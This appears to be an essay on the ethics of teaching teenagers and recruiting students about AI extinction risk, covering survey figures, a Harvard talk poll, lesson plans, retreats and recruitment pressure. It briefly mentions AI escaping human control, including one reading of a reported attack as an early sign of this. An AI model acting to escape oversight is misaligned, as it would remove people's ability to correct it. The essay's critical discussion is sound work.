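"The typical AI researcher says 5%" is accurate. A sixteen-year-old may find it reassuring, or she may think of a plane with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing. She may also assume that scientists have calculated the risk. Newspaper headlines encouraged that assumption in January 2024. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That wording presents a wide spread of guesses as an agreed estimate. It also omits that the 5% includes disempowerment, which people might survive.

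"On average, AI researchers say 16%" is accurate, but it sounds like the odds in Russian roulette, and few listeners will guess that a minority with very high estimates raised the average. "Up to half of AI researchers think there is at least a one in ten chance" is also true, but a pupil is likely to remember it as half of all scientists thinking we are doomed. It gives only the top of the range, and it groups someone who said 10% with someone who said 90%.

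Wording can slant even the median. AI Impacts describes it as researchers putting "at least a 5% chance" on extinction or a similar outcome, but a median of 5% equally means that half of them said 5% or less.

A fair slide gives several of these figures together and tells pupils where they came from. It could read:

In October 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will one day cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human power. Half of them said 5% or less. The average was 16%, because some gave very high numbers. On similar questions, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave a chance of 10% or more. Most of the researchers invited did not reply. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, and nobody can measure the real chance.

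On a slide, the range of expert estimates would look better as a row of dots, each standing for an imaginary researcher, than as a long written description. Pupils could also mark their own estimates on the same line before they see the dots.

### What an hour's talk did at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured how one catastrophe talk affected its audience's estimates. About 180 people came to the event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One objection was that systems trained on human writing might be better placed to understand human values. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

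Eighty-nine people filled in an optional, anonymous poll both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment by picking one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, so a speaker who wants the event to seem influential will quote the median. Most participants (54) stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

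The 15 newcomers, who had previously heard only a little about the subject, changed their estimates the most. Nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, an average increase of 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also grew the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

Kestin and Soares think this growing confidence reflects greater clarity. It could also mean that an hour with a persuasive advocate left people surer about a question that still divides researchers. The experts' answers give some support to the second reading. People more and less familiar with the subject started with similar estimates, but after the talk the less familiar tended to give higher ones. If the newcomers had been catching up with what experts know, the groups' estimates shouldn't have diverged.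 But ten experts are too few to prove much, and they had probably heard most of the arguments before.

The study has other weaknesses. Soares, who gave the talk, helped write the study. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted until the following week. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. They reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when the talk might have changed how they judged it. Some may have felt pressure to give the answers the speaker wanted, though anonymity should have reduced it.

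Only four of the 89 people polled were undergraduates, and the poll had no category for school pupils. It may well underestimate the effect on a younger audience, since Knoll and colleagues found that younger people shift their ratings of risk further towards other people's. But nobody has tested this with a talk on AI.

An organiser could easily run the same poll at her own events. If newcomers' estimates always go up, whoever speaks, she should suspect that the objections aren't getting a proper hearing. This may have happened at Harvard partly because Kestin raised the objections and Soares answered them, whereas a sceptic who believed them would have had a reply.

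### False balance and false consensus

A debate can also mislead an audience if the debaters are badly chosen. If Soares debates someone who thinks the danger is zero, a pupil who splits the difference will come away with an estimate of about 50%, ten times the median researcher's answer in 2023. Neither debater represents the many researchers who think, without much certainty, that catastrophe is unlikely but possible.

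People who are new to a subject are especially tempted to split the difference between experts. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that people often say "50%" to mean that they have no idea. Some of the Harvard audience may have done this before the talk by choosing the middle band, which was labelled "roughly a coin flip". A speaker should therefore tell pupils that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and means something different from 50%.

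Treating established facts as one side's opinion is also false balance. A speaker doesn't need to find someone to deny OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack, just as a geography teacher doesn't need to find someone to deny climate warming. She does need to present different views about what the attack means. One person may see it as an early sign of AI escaping human control, and another as a security failure of the kind that engineers learn to prevent.

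A speaker can exaggerate either how much experts agree that AI is dangerous or how much they agree that it is safe. A campaigner can show a slide of the famous people who signed the 2023 statement and let the class assume that they all expect disaster, though the statement gives no probability. A sceptic can quote the 3% from the London survey and add that serious researchers aren't worried. The evidence is genuine in both cases, and pupils won't notice the problem unless the speaker tells them what the signatories or respondents were asked.

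A speaker may share her own opinion. The Department for Education lets teachers share their political views if they don't present them as fact and mention that others disagree. Tillson points out that "I believe this" puts less pressure on a listener than "this is true". The speaker could give her own estimate near the end, after the pupils have written down theirs. She should still be open about her aims, including any hope of recruiting the pupils.

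### A lesson plan from 2025

Most teachers who cover AI catastrophe will use material they found online rather than a visiting speaker. Michaelsen's 2025 *Lesson Plan* is a typical example. Students first read a Guardian article in which the physicist Max Tegmark urges AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of their systems, as scientists calculated the chance of igniting the atmosphere before the first nuclear test. They mark up the article's ethical dilemmas, historical analogies and techniques for creating urgency or doubt. After a discussion, they write an essay that must include at least one counterargument.

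The discussion questions are good. Students consider whether fears about AI are comparable to those about the nuclear test or exaggerated, what they can't learn about extinction from mathematical models, and whether the media are informing or alarming them. They also compare how sources treat the subject and look for what each leaves out. The plan doesn't push them towards a conclusion, so it seems to pass Hand's test, and a teacher could use it in England without promoting a partisan view.

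The readings are weaker. Michaelsen promises a diversity of perspectives, but the extra material consists of an overview of AI safety as a policy issue, a LinkedIn summary of Tegmark's work and a general website about AI. One essay prompt mentions a range of expert opinion "from Tegmark to AI skeptics", but no sceptic is named or assigned. In the Guardian article, Tegmark puts the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence at 90%. A student who did all the reading might never learn that the median researcher had said 5%. Students could look this up themselves, but those who most need a second opinion are the least likely to do so.

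The essay prompts also make the disagreement seem narrower than it is. One asks whether fear of AI escaping control is justified or "a barrier to innovation", which suggests that the main reason to resist the fear is that it slows companies down. LeCun resists it because he thinks it rests on a mistake about intelligence. Jecker and colleagues object that it draws attention away from people who are already being hurt. Neither argument has much to do with innovation, so a student would struggle to fit them into the essay.

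The nuclear comparison needs more explanation from the teacher than the plan provides. The physicists of 1945 could calculate whether the atmosphere would catch fire because they had equations for how a nuclear reaction spreads, but nobody has equations for what goals an advanced AI system will have. Tegmark calls the probability of losing control the "Compton constant", and an estimate of 90% depends on assumptions that other experts reject. Asking students to list those assumptions would be a good exercise, probably better than asking whether they find the number frightening.

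A teacher could fix the plan in an evening. She could replace the LinkedIn summary with a few pages by Narayanan and Kapoor, and add the University of Washington's short article about Jecker's objections. She could print the slide with the survey results next to Tegmark's 90% and ask why the figures are so far apart. She could also add a third essay title, on whether a school with only one lesson on AI should use it to teach about extinction.

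## Should a group say at the outset that it fears extinction and wants recruits?

A speaker can describe the experts' disagreement fairly and still mislead students about why she invited them. A student who signs up for "an introduction to AI safety" may not know that the people running it think AI could kill everyone, or that they hope she will make the subject her career. Telling her at the outset is honest, but it may frighten her before anyone has explained the argument. If the group waits, she may spend several evenings there and make friends before she learns the group's purpose.

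### What organisers voted for

The 2024 guide *AI Safety University Organizing* is based on an online meeting, written retrospectives from seven universities, and a vote at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups. About 15 organisers voted on 21 claims, recording whether they agreed, disagreed or wanted to discuss each one.

Nine of the 15 people agreed that advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risks, and 0.5 disagreed. On whether organisers should be as truthful as possible in their outreach, "including being ~doomy", 3.5 agreed and eight disagreed. The half-votes presumably came from people who were torn, and the rest of the 15 apparently took no side.

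The claim these organisers rejected combined truthfulness with a gloomy tone, so the vote doesn't show that most of them are willing to deceive students. An organiser who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% could vote no because sounding doomy would mislead people. Another might vote no because he is happy to let newcomers believe something false, and their votes would look the same in the poll. Eight people wanted to discuss this claim, while three wanted to discuss the one about advertising. The workshop took up the claims with the most requests, yet the published takeaways have no entry on doominess.

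The vote for mentioning catastrophic risk is also weaker support for candour than it looks, because organisers thought groups had a lot of latitude in how to phrase it. One phrase they suggested was "risks from advanced AI". A first-year who reads that on a poster may think of fake videos or of losing her first job, so an organiser could vote for mentioning catastrophic risk and still not tell her about it.

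Some groups are much clearer about their aims. One told applicants to its *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* that the course focused mainly on preventing catastrophic risks from future AI systems, because it thought these risks were neglected. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, told applicants in 2026 that its programme was meant as a first step towards exploring a career in technical AI safety research.

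### When gradual teaching becomes concealment

An organiser who had helped start a group at the University of Buenos Aires described a gentler approach in a comment on the guide. At first the group put little emphasis on catastrophic risks. It presented its course as an exploration of AI's risks and effects on society, and introduced the heavier topics through the readings, so that participants came to them through "a gradual realization". One regular, a physics professor, had come to learn how to reduce bias in her research and discovered that AI safety was much bigger than she expected.

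Teaching the subject in that order is fine, because students can't judge the argument about AI with the wrong aims until they know roughly how developers train AI systems. A course on Nazi Germany may take weeks to reach the Holocaust, but everyone who enrols expects it to. Gradual teaching becomes concealment when the organisers know that the course leads to the topic of extinction and describe it so that students won't expect this. One check is whether the plan would still work if the discussion leader explained the order of topics at the first meeting.

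It's hard to judge the Buenos Aires course from one comment. The professor kept coming, but she was an established academic who could easily have left, and organisers hear much less from people who stop attending. A first-year who has made friends in the group by week five would find it harder to object that this isn't what she signed up for.

Critics of effective altruism have made a similar complaint about the whole movement. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) argued that it had operated on two levels from the start, presenting global poverty to the public and new recruits while its core focused on AI and other existential risks. She described the second agenda as "hidden in plain sight". A movement that publishes so much can usually conceal an agenda this way because newcomers don't know what to look for.

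A student organiser at Bath raised the same problem from inside the movement in *Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?* (2025). The organiser admitted to instinctively mentioning climate change and pandemics before AI at the group's stall. One member interested in conservation then went to a student conference in London, where about half the organisations worked on AI, and came back wondering whether the movement had much to offer her. The organiser called this a "bait and switch" and suggested telling newcomers that most of the movement's funding and jobs are in AI safety and other work on the long-term future. Such a disclosure would have to be accurate, and a commenter doubted that this one was, since the charity evaluator GiveWell still had the largest pot of money.

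The Bath organiser thought a two-minute pitch was too short to cover all this, and that it mattered more in follow-up conversations and the first few meetings. That's reasonable when a group has to explain how a movement divides its money among many causes. An AI safety group has less excuse for waiting, because it can say "we think AI could kill everyone" in about two seconds.

### Leading with jobs and children

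Some campaigners would leave extinction out of the opening because they think it doesn't motivate people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommended starting with harms that people can easily picture. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

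Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers that nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. Their method also forces people to rank messages, so it can show that a message about jobs ranks above one about extinction, but not whether either would get anyone to sign a petition, or whether the extinction message put anyone off. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth out of six, so the case for avoiding it is weaker for first-year students than for the general public.

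The larger aim is to create public demand for safety tests, audits and legal liability, which might also reduce catastrophic risks. A campaigner who doesn't mention those risks at the outset is being mostly fair to an adult who signs a petition for safety tests because she is worried about her job. She wants the tests, and his further reasons don't change what she has signed, though he should give them if she asks.

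A student group usually wants more than a signature from a newcomer. It wants her to spend weeks on the subject and perhaps change her degree. If the group doesn't mention extinction, it leaves out its main reason for asking. Campaigners like this approach partly because it reaches people who would turn away from talk of extinction. If the first-year is one of those people, the group has withheld the fact that would have changed her mind about coming.

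The messages about children could also distress a young audience. In focus groups, people repeatedly mentioned news stories linking chatbots to the suicides of two teenagers. Parents may need to know about these cases, but opening a talk to sixteen-year-olds with the death of a boy their own age would hardly be gentler than opening with extinction.

### The case for bluntness

Soares thinks softening the message is a mistake even for campaigners. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argued in 2025 that people who fear extinction should say so plainly, because listeners notice when a modest request doesn't match an enormous danger. His example was SB 1047, a failed Californian bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He thought anyone who expected everyone to die would surely ask for more than that, and that "people can often tell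 when you're being fishy". A student might also find a poster offering pizza and a chat about AI and society fishy once she learns that the organisers fear extinction.

His evidence is thin. It consists mainly of conversations with officials and early praise for his own book, and none of it concerns teenagers. Five of the seven or so national security professionals he approached praised the book strongly, but most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. A friend who had helped draft SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson from its failure and thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed.

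But Soares distinguishes candor from tone, which the OASIS claim treated as the same thing. By cowardice he means hiding what you believe, whatever your tone, so a group can be fully candid in one calm sentence. Some of his other advice suits officials better than teenagers. If someone is dismissive, he suggests asking what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. A senator can brush that question off, but it would probably make a sixteen-year-old stop raising doubts.

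### What to disclose before an event

Before deciding whether to attend, a listener needs to know the group's main concern, who funds it, whether its organisers or staff are paid, whether it hopes to recruit her, and what records it keeps.

A student group that receives money from Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, which it can spend on anything from computing power to pizza, should say so in its notice. Most first-years won't recognize the name Kairos, so the notice should also mention Kairos's funder, Coefficient Giving. Their support doesn't make the catastrophe argument wrong, but speakers who invite students to ask what AI companies stand to gain should also disclose what they stand to gain themselves.

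A group can be separate from the campus effective altruism (EA) club, but if the two share organisers or a funder, the group should disclose that on its website. At OASIS, 3.5 organisers agreed that it was fine to co-host social events with the campus EA club, and nine disagreed. Some organisers worried that EA's reputation would hurt their groups.

Students will probably find it hard to guess who is paid. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) stopped offering stipends to undergraduate organisers in January 2025. It kept them for graduate students running groups outside EA, partly because paying graduates for their time seemed less unusual, according to *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group*. Kairos also lets graduate students apply for a stipend. A graduate student who leads a group's discussions may therefore be paid, even though the undergraduates recruiting for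 it are probably volunteers.

Organisers discuss recruitment openly with each other. In their 2024 guide, they describe steering students into "high-impact positions in the field" as a key part of a club's purpose. They should be as open with the students, and should also explain what happens to names and email addresses, who else sees them, and whether anyone keeps notes on people who seem promising.

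A notice for a talk by an imaginary student society could cover all this in three sentences:

"At this talk, members of Northfield AI Safety will argue that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Many experts think this is unlikely, and you'll have plenty of time to disagree. We hope some of you will join our course and eventually work on AI safety. None of the organisers is paid, and Kairos, an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, is buying the pizza. You don't have to sign in. If you leave your email address, we'll use it only to tell you about our events, won't share it, and will delete it in June or whenever you ask. We won't keep any other notes on who came."

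The notice mentions extinction without describing anybody's death, and people can read it alone and decide not to come. An honest notice probably can't be gentler, though a student who is already very anxious may still find it upsetting. The society must also keep its promises. If it picks out likely recruits during the talk and writes their names down afterwards, the notice's last sentence is false.

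### Will disclosure put people off?

Some people who would have enjoyed the talk will see the word "kill" and stay away. The physics professor in Buenos Aires might have been one of them. Nobody appears to have measured how many students a candid notice deters, but researchers have studied a similar question in hiring, where some employers give applicants a realistic preview of the job, including its drawbacks.

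In *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (1998), Jean Phillips combined 40 studies and found that people who received realistic previews were less likely to drop out of the hiring process and less likely to quit later. However, QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a guide for employers, warns that previews make an organisation less attractive, so employers short of applicants should be careful. Both could be true if honesty keeps people who have already applied but discourages others from applying. A club's poster is aimed at people who haven't applied. QIC-WD suggests giving the preview after hiring instead, which for a club would mean telling students that it fears extinction only after they had joined.

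Candour can also leave a group with an audience that already agrees with it. The Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied had a title that made its subject obvious. Of the 89 people polled, 42 had already heard a great deal about the subject or considered themselves experts, and only one had heard nothing. Before the talk began, 57% put the chance of catastrophe at 40% or more. This was a book event with a well-known speaker, so the title alone doesn't explain who came, but a student society that wants real discussion has reason to worry about attracting mostly people who already agree.

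The Bath organiser had the same worry, but thought that vague introductions also select for believers, just later, after everyone else has wasted their time. That seems right. A society can also invite sceptics and put one on the panel, which would help the discussion more than a vague poster would. To reach people like the physics professor, it can hold a session that really is about bias in research, with a speaker who knows the subject, and state its main concern at the bottom of the flyer.

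## When does an invitation become pressure?

A student can know what a group wants from her and still find it hard to say no. By the last night of a retreat, the other students may be her friends, someone may have paid for her flight, and everyone she admires may seem to agree about AI. This is commitment pressure, meaning social, emotional or material influence that makes it harder to doubt, delay or decline. Not all commitment pressure is manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but their accounts help to show what can make an invitation wrong.

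### A test for organisers

On one account, a manipulator gets around the other person's reasoning. That would include subliminal advertising, if it worked, but also a lot of harmless behaviour. People dress up for a job interview to make an impression that tells the employer little about them, and *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that it would be odd to call that manipulation. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. An organiser would be playing on a weakness if he noticed that a first-year was lonely and let her see that friendship depended on agreeing with him.

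*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weak points in how someone makes decisions. People who persuade or coerce us usually do so openly, but we find out about manipulation afterwards, if at all, and then feel "played".

Their account suggests that an organiser can test his own methods by asking whether they would still work if the student knew why he was using them. If he tells her that the retreat is almost full, this would lose its effect if she knew that he says it to everyone to stop them thinking it over. But if he gives her an article because he finds it convincing, she can know that and still be convinced.

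The test does not detect pressure that is applied openly. A student whose friends nag her to come on a retreat knows what they are doing and why, but may give in anyway. So the organiser also has to consider what she would lose by saying no.

Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify manipulation, and an organiser who expects AI to kill everyone may think that preventing this is such a benefit. But he could have given the student the argument openly. He also needs people around him who joined for good reasons and will tell him if he is wrong about AI.

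### Alice and Bob

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022) criticises EA student groups. The writer had known about the movement for years before starting university, but was put off by the local group's offer of a friendly walk with career advice, which seemed to be trying too hard. *Bad Omens* describes organisers who introduced the movement by reading from prepared scripts, recorded details of private conversations in a contact database without asking, and measured success by the number of "highly engaged" new members. One organiser admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make those moves.

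The writer invents two students at the first session of an introductory fellowship. Alice has met communists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and other people with strange ideas, and she expects such people to have arguments she can't answer on the spot. She disputes some of the fellowship's assumptions. The leaders thank her, don't really reply, and build the rest of the session on the same assumptions. Bob has no idea what to do with his life and would secretly like someone to tell him. He finds the arguments thrilling, partly because they come with a purpose and a group of friends, and he wouldn't know how to tell if they were wrong.

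An organiser who measures success by how many students he persuades will spend his time on those who are easily convinced. Each such choice may be sensible, but a group that keeps making it will lose the students most likely to notice its mistakes. The easily convinced students may also be worse off, since they might change their degrees for a cause they can't evaluate. A good organiser would slow them down.

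Alice and Bob are only an illustration. One commenter called them "the merest speculation" and said it would be just as easy to invent a Cindy and a Dennis, where the sceptic joins and the aimless believer goes to another stall. The example is based on the experiences of the writer and four friends, only one of whom had taken the fellowship. Like Alice, that friend said the organisers invited criticism, thanked him for it and carried on as before.

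Another commenter, who had organised in Cambridge since 2015, overheard about ten small groups at a freshers' fair calling the movement a cult after leaving its stall. They made up perhaps 1% of the two or three thousand people who passed that day. The accounts of the friends and the fair don't show how common such practices are, but they are useful because people who walk away from a group rarely explain why.

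The writer recommends that organisers avoid anything many people would find creepy if they knew about it, which is close to the test above. A prepared talk is fine, since lecturers use notes too. These scripts were a problem because organisers had designed them to convert people, and a listener who learned this would stop trusting the speaker. Contact records are easier to fix. The organiser can ask the student before writing anything down and then show them the notes.

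### From first-year to president

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) is a first-person account by a former president of Columbia University's EA group. He joined its introductory fellowship in the spring of his first year. Within three months, the movement had flown him to a conference in San Francisco, where he had about 30 one-to-one meetings, and then to a retreat that seemed exclusive. People there discussed ideas that were new to him, and he mostly nodded along. He knew that no single conversation should change his mind much, but almost everyone told him that AI safety mattered most, and he went home believing it.

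He found that people in the movement rewarded him socially for saying so. Nobody asked him to defend the view, but he had to explain himself when he later gave it up. He decided that he had been "duped" only after several months and some rereading of the movement's critics.

Meanwhile, he had become president and was doing similar things to other students. In the last week of a fellowship he led, he asked five participants to name the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the three who said global health or climate change. He also held a retreat for newcomers from four universities. The atmosphere was good, but he felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them.

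Dave thinks retreats weaken people's judgement in several ways. The place is unfamiliar, so a newcomer is reluctant to stand out by disagreeing. For up to five days, confident people make claims about subjects she knows little about, and she has no time to look up the counterarguments. By the time she can read them at home, she trusts the clever people she met, so the counterarguments are less likely to persuade her.

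A newcomer who hears the same thing in 30 conference meetings may treat it as 30 separate pieces of evidence. If most of the people she met have read the same books and attended the same events, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that, and nobody there has much reason to tell her.

Dave admits that his account is angrier than he intended and rests mainly on Columbia. He knows about other selective American universities only from what organisers there told him. He also suspects that he exaggerates the power of discussion leaders. He thinks most people who become highly engaged already hold a compatible worldview when they arrive. His own retreat supports this, since it persuaded nobody. If he is right, groups end up agreeing about AI mainly because those who disagree leave, which calls for a different remedy from curbing persuasive speakers.

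### The case for retreats

tlevin (2022), in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats*, argued that a retreat could achieve in a day or two what might otherwise take months. In a classroom, he wrote, students discuss ideas without considering what they mean for their own lives, and high-achieving students choose careers largely according to who they think they are. A retreat gives them time to reconsider, and people to do it with. He advised spending at least one night away, preferably two, and keeping newcomers to under half of those present. He guessed that 5–10% of participants changed their priorities in a major way, which would be two or three people at a retreat of 30.

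Supporters and critics of retreats largely agree that being away from ordinary life with committed people can help a student act on something she already believed, or can lead her to commit before she has thought through her doubts. The organiser can't easily tell which is happening, and the student may not know either.

The head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replied to Dave's post with a defence of retreats based on her own experience. She wrote that students rarely have time to think about large questions, and that meeting people who work on them makes such work seem possible. She had often felt out of place at her first few retreats but valued them in hindsight, partly because she could return to another community where people would challenge the ideas. She added that her team's most common reason for declining to support a student group was that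 its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding them.

Other commenters questioned Dave's evidence. One said that two out of five people choosing AI safety was a weak sign of groupthink, and that a better test would be whether they could explain the view in their own words. Another pointed out that nobody needs a background in climate science to think climate change is the most important problem. Several recalled senior people pressing them hard to justify their concern about AI. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada, whose group ran no introductory fellowship and paid nobody, had seen none of the problems and suggested the title "Columbia EA Needs Fixing". But a student who had helped restart a group elsewhere described "an almost identical experience" to Dave's, and had left because the others wouldn't engage with criticism of AI safety.

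The most useful comment came from someone who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshops deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people more open to changing how they think. The commenter considered this risky but was impressed that the workshops used it only to teach better ways of thinking, not to convince participants of any conclusion. Many of the staff felt strongly about protecting the world from catastrophe, yet the commenter never came across any discussion of applying the techniques to AI safety. A retreat on AI catastrophe could follow the same rule by waiting until people have gone home to ask them for any commitment.

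### Small requests and larger ones

A student who goes from accepting free pizza to changing careers does so in many small steps, and psychologists have studied whether agreeing to one step makes people more likely to agree to the next. In a 1966 study, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, to ask a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked the same women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received no earlier call.

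In a second experiment, some residents agreed to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, a different person asked whether they would have a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. About three-quarters agreed, compared with fewer than one in five residents who had received no earlier request. The usual explanation is that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as helpful and want to act consistently.

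This became known as the **foot-in-the-door effect**, though later experiments mostly found it to be weaker. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the research in 1983, the average effect was small, and nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite one.

In 1978, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked psychology students to take part in a study that started at seven in the morning. They told some students the time at the outset and others only after they had agreed. About a quarter of the first group turned up, compared with about half of the second. A club that mentions extinction, or its hope of recruiting, only after a student has joined uses the same tendency to follow through after agreeing, whether or not it means to.

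These experiments probably help predict whether a student who has finished a fellowship will agree to a retreat, but they are much less useful for predicting whether she will change careers, which takes years and gives her many chances to reconsider. Freedman and Fraser recorded only whether people agreed, and never sent the men or put up the large sign. Students often leave AI safety groups, as many did at Georgia Tech. Small steps are also a sensible way to try something out, provided each new request is a separate question and nobody treats the last yes as a promise.

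### The Stanford funnel

Before its first year, Stanford AI Alignment wrote down its method more fully than most groups have. In *The Tree of Life* (2022), Gabriel Mukobi drew the plan as a tree. The soil was a wide pool of students, reached through email lists and short announcements in lectures. The roots were a "funnel", a reading group that would show who was interested and suitable. Promising students would become core members and move up the trunk, a "pipeline" of training and personal advice. The trunk led to the branches, a network of people working in the field.

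The introductory session would hold students "captive with free food and books for an hour" and finish with a sign-up form. Organisers would run it in roughly the first two weeks of term, so that students committed to the group before they committed to anything else. In the reading group, students would write a question beside their names in a spreadsheet that the others could see, to encourage them to do the reading. Core members would work together every week and make pledges to the group about what they would get done. The main measure of success would be how many students the group steered into AI alignment careers they would not otherwise have chosen, balanced by how able they were, the sense of community and the group's reputation.

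Some of this is only good organisation described in sales terms. Mukobi expected many students to drop out, thought that was fine, and didn't want to push people into careers that wouldn't suit them. He was also fairly open with students about the subject. The Anchorage Daily News reported in July 2023 that his September 2022 email to them mentioned "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment" alongside an offer of free boba tea.

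Other parts of the plan are harder to defend. If a first-year learned that the early date was meant to reach her before she had considered other options, she might reasonably decide to consider them. The plan also advised the group not to approach professors who disagreed with it until it had a stronger reputation, even though those professors were the people on campus best able to answer its arguments. Most of the group's members were too new to answer those arguments themselves.

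Stanford's students may not have gone through all of this. In June 2023 Mukobi added a note that the group had diverged significantly from some of the plans.

### Seven ordinary practices

Free food passes the test easily, because everyone knows why a student society buys pizza and people come anyway. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists doing someone a small favour to make her feel obliged as a manipulative tactic, but a slice of pizza in a crowded room creates very little obligation. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* accepts food as a reward for turning up, but objects when people earn respect and friends only by saying that AI safety matters. Free books caused more suspicion than food. People compared them to free Bibles, and a group in Boston lends its books instead.

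Discussion groups have to be small, so selective entry is often unavoidable. But selection also makes a place feel like an honour, and people tend to value what they had to work for. In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked its dull discussion more than women who got in easily. Organisers should publish how they select applicants and never count agreement with catastrophe arguments in an applicant's favour. Organisers who call a retreat exclusive but admit nearly everyone who is keen are relying on applicants not knowing how easy it is to get in.

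Paid travel allows students to attend who otherwise couldn't afford to, which is a strong reason to offer it. But a flight is a much larger favour than a pizza, and a student 3,000 miles from home can't easily leave when she has had enough. The organiser should book a ticket she can change, pay for it regardless of what she says or which sessions she skips, and tell her this before she accepts. Choosing a venue an hour away by train would avoid most of the problem.

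Some students get more from a one-to-one meeting than from a month of talks, because they can ask about their own situation. The meeting also puts more pressure on them, since it takes some courage to disagree with a friendly older student in person. The invitation should state its purpose. "I'd like to see whether you might want to help run the group" is easy to refuse, while "let's get coffee" becomes awkward once the student learns the real reason. If the student doesn't reply, one reminder is enough.

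Some pledges are harmless, such as telling a study group that you will finish a problem sheet by Friday, and they work just as well when everyone knows why they are making them. But a first-year who tells 30 people that she will devote her career to AI safety will find it embarrassing to change her mind, even though changing her mind is much of what the first year of university is for. No group should ask students for a public career pledge, even informally at a closing session where everybody shares their plans.

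**Urgency** is the hardest practice to judge, because many organisers sincerely believe that time is short. They may say so and explain why, but it rarely follows that a particular student must decide this week. If an application closes on Sunday, the organiser can tell her the Monday before. He can also suggest that she decide at home, since undergraduates seem to take more risks in company than alone. If he extends the deadline whenever a promising student misses it, its only purpose was to hurry people.

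Paid organisers are unusual in student societies, and the sums in Dave's time were large. The Anchorage Daily News reported that undergraduate leaders could receive as much as $80,000 a year from Open Philanthropy. The full-time range started at $45,000, and the funder paid less for part-time work. Most organisers worked 15 hours a week or less, and 15 hours would earn roughly $17,000 to $30,000 a year if pay were prorated from a 40-hour week. Dave called his own pay "outrageous" and doubted that it made him or others work harder. One commenter suggested that someone whose income depends on promoting AI safety may gradually come to believe in it more, without noticing. The head of CEA's team replied that pay had let her run a group instead of taking other part-time jobs. If the person advising a student is paid, the student also needs to know whether that funding depends on how many people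 the adviser recruits.

### What has changed since

The clearest change is that Open Philanthropy ended its stipends for undergraduate organisers. Some people also changed their minds about retreats. In August 2023 tlevin stopped endorsing his own post, partly because he thought Dave's criticism had some merit. He now wanted university groups to focus on learning and working together on campus, and thought any off-campus event should have a specific topic and audience.

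Retreats continue, though. The Centre for Effective Altruism's guide for organisers, updated in September 2024, includes a section on community health, but the Centre still attributes much of a retreat's value to simply bringing members together and feeding them. In 2026 Kairos was still running three-day workshops, and Georgia Tech's organisers were still concentrating on a few promising people. Undergraduates now seem less likely to be recruited by someone on a salary, but the methods that Dave and *Bad Omens* raised concerns about are still in use.

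### Seven weeks that are easy to leave

Dave wrote a parody of his fellowship's syllabus and admits that the parody is exaggerated. It begins with charity and animals, then turns to the end of the world, future generations and AI. In week seven, the leader asks what everyone thinks and lectures anyone who disagrees. In week eight, the leader tells them all to go to a conference or a retreat. An AI safety group running a similar course could end it after week seven, without telling students to attend an event.

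| Week | Subject | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How developers train AI systems, and what the systems can do | States the group's aims and starts a shared list of objections |
| 2 | The catastrophe argument, in an advocate's own words | Asks each student to write down the step she finds weakest |
| 3 | Critics of those steps | Invites someone who really holds the sceptical view, and mostly listens |
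| 4 | Recent incidents involving AI agents | Gives an alarmed and an unalarmed explanation of each |
| 5 | Harm that AI is already doing | Lets students argue that this matters more |
| 6 | Research, regulation and a pause | Covers what each would cost and who opposes it |
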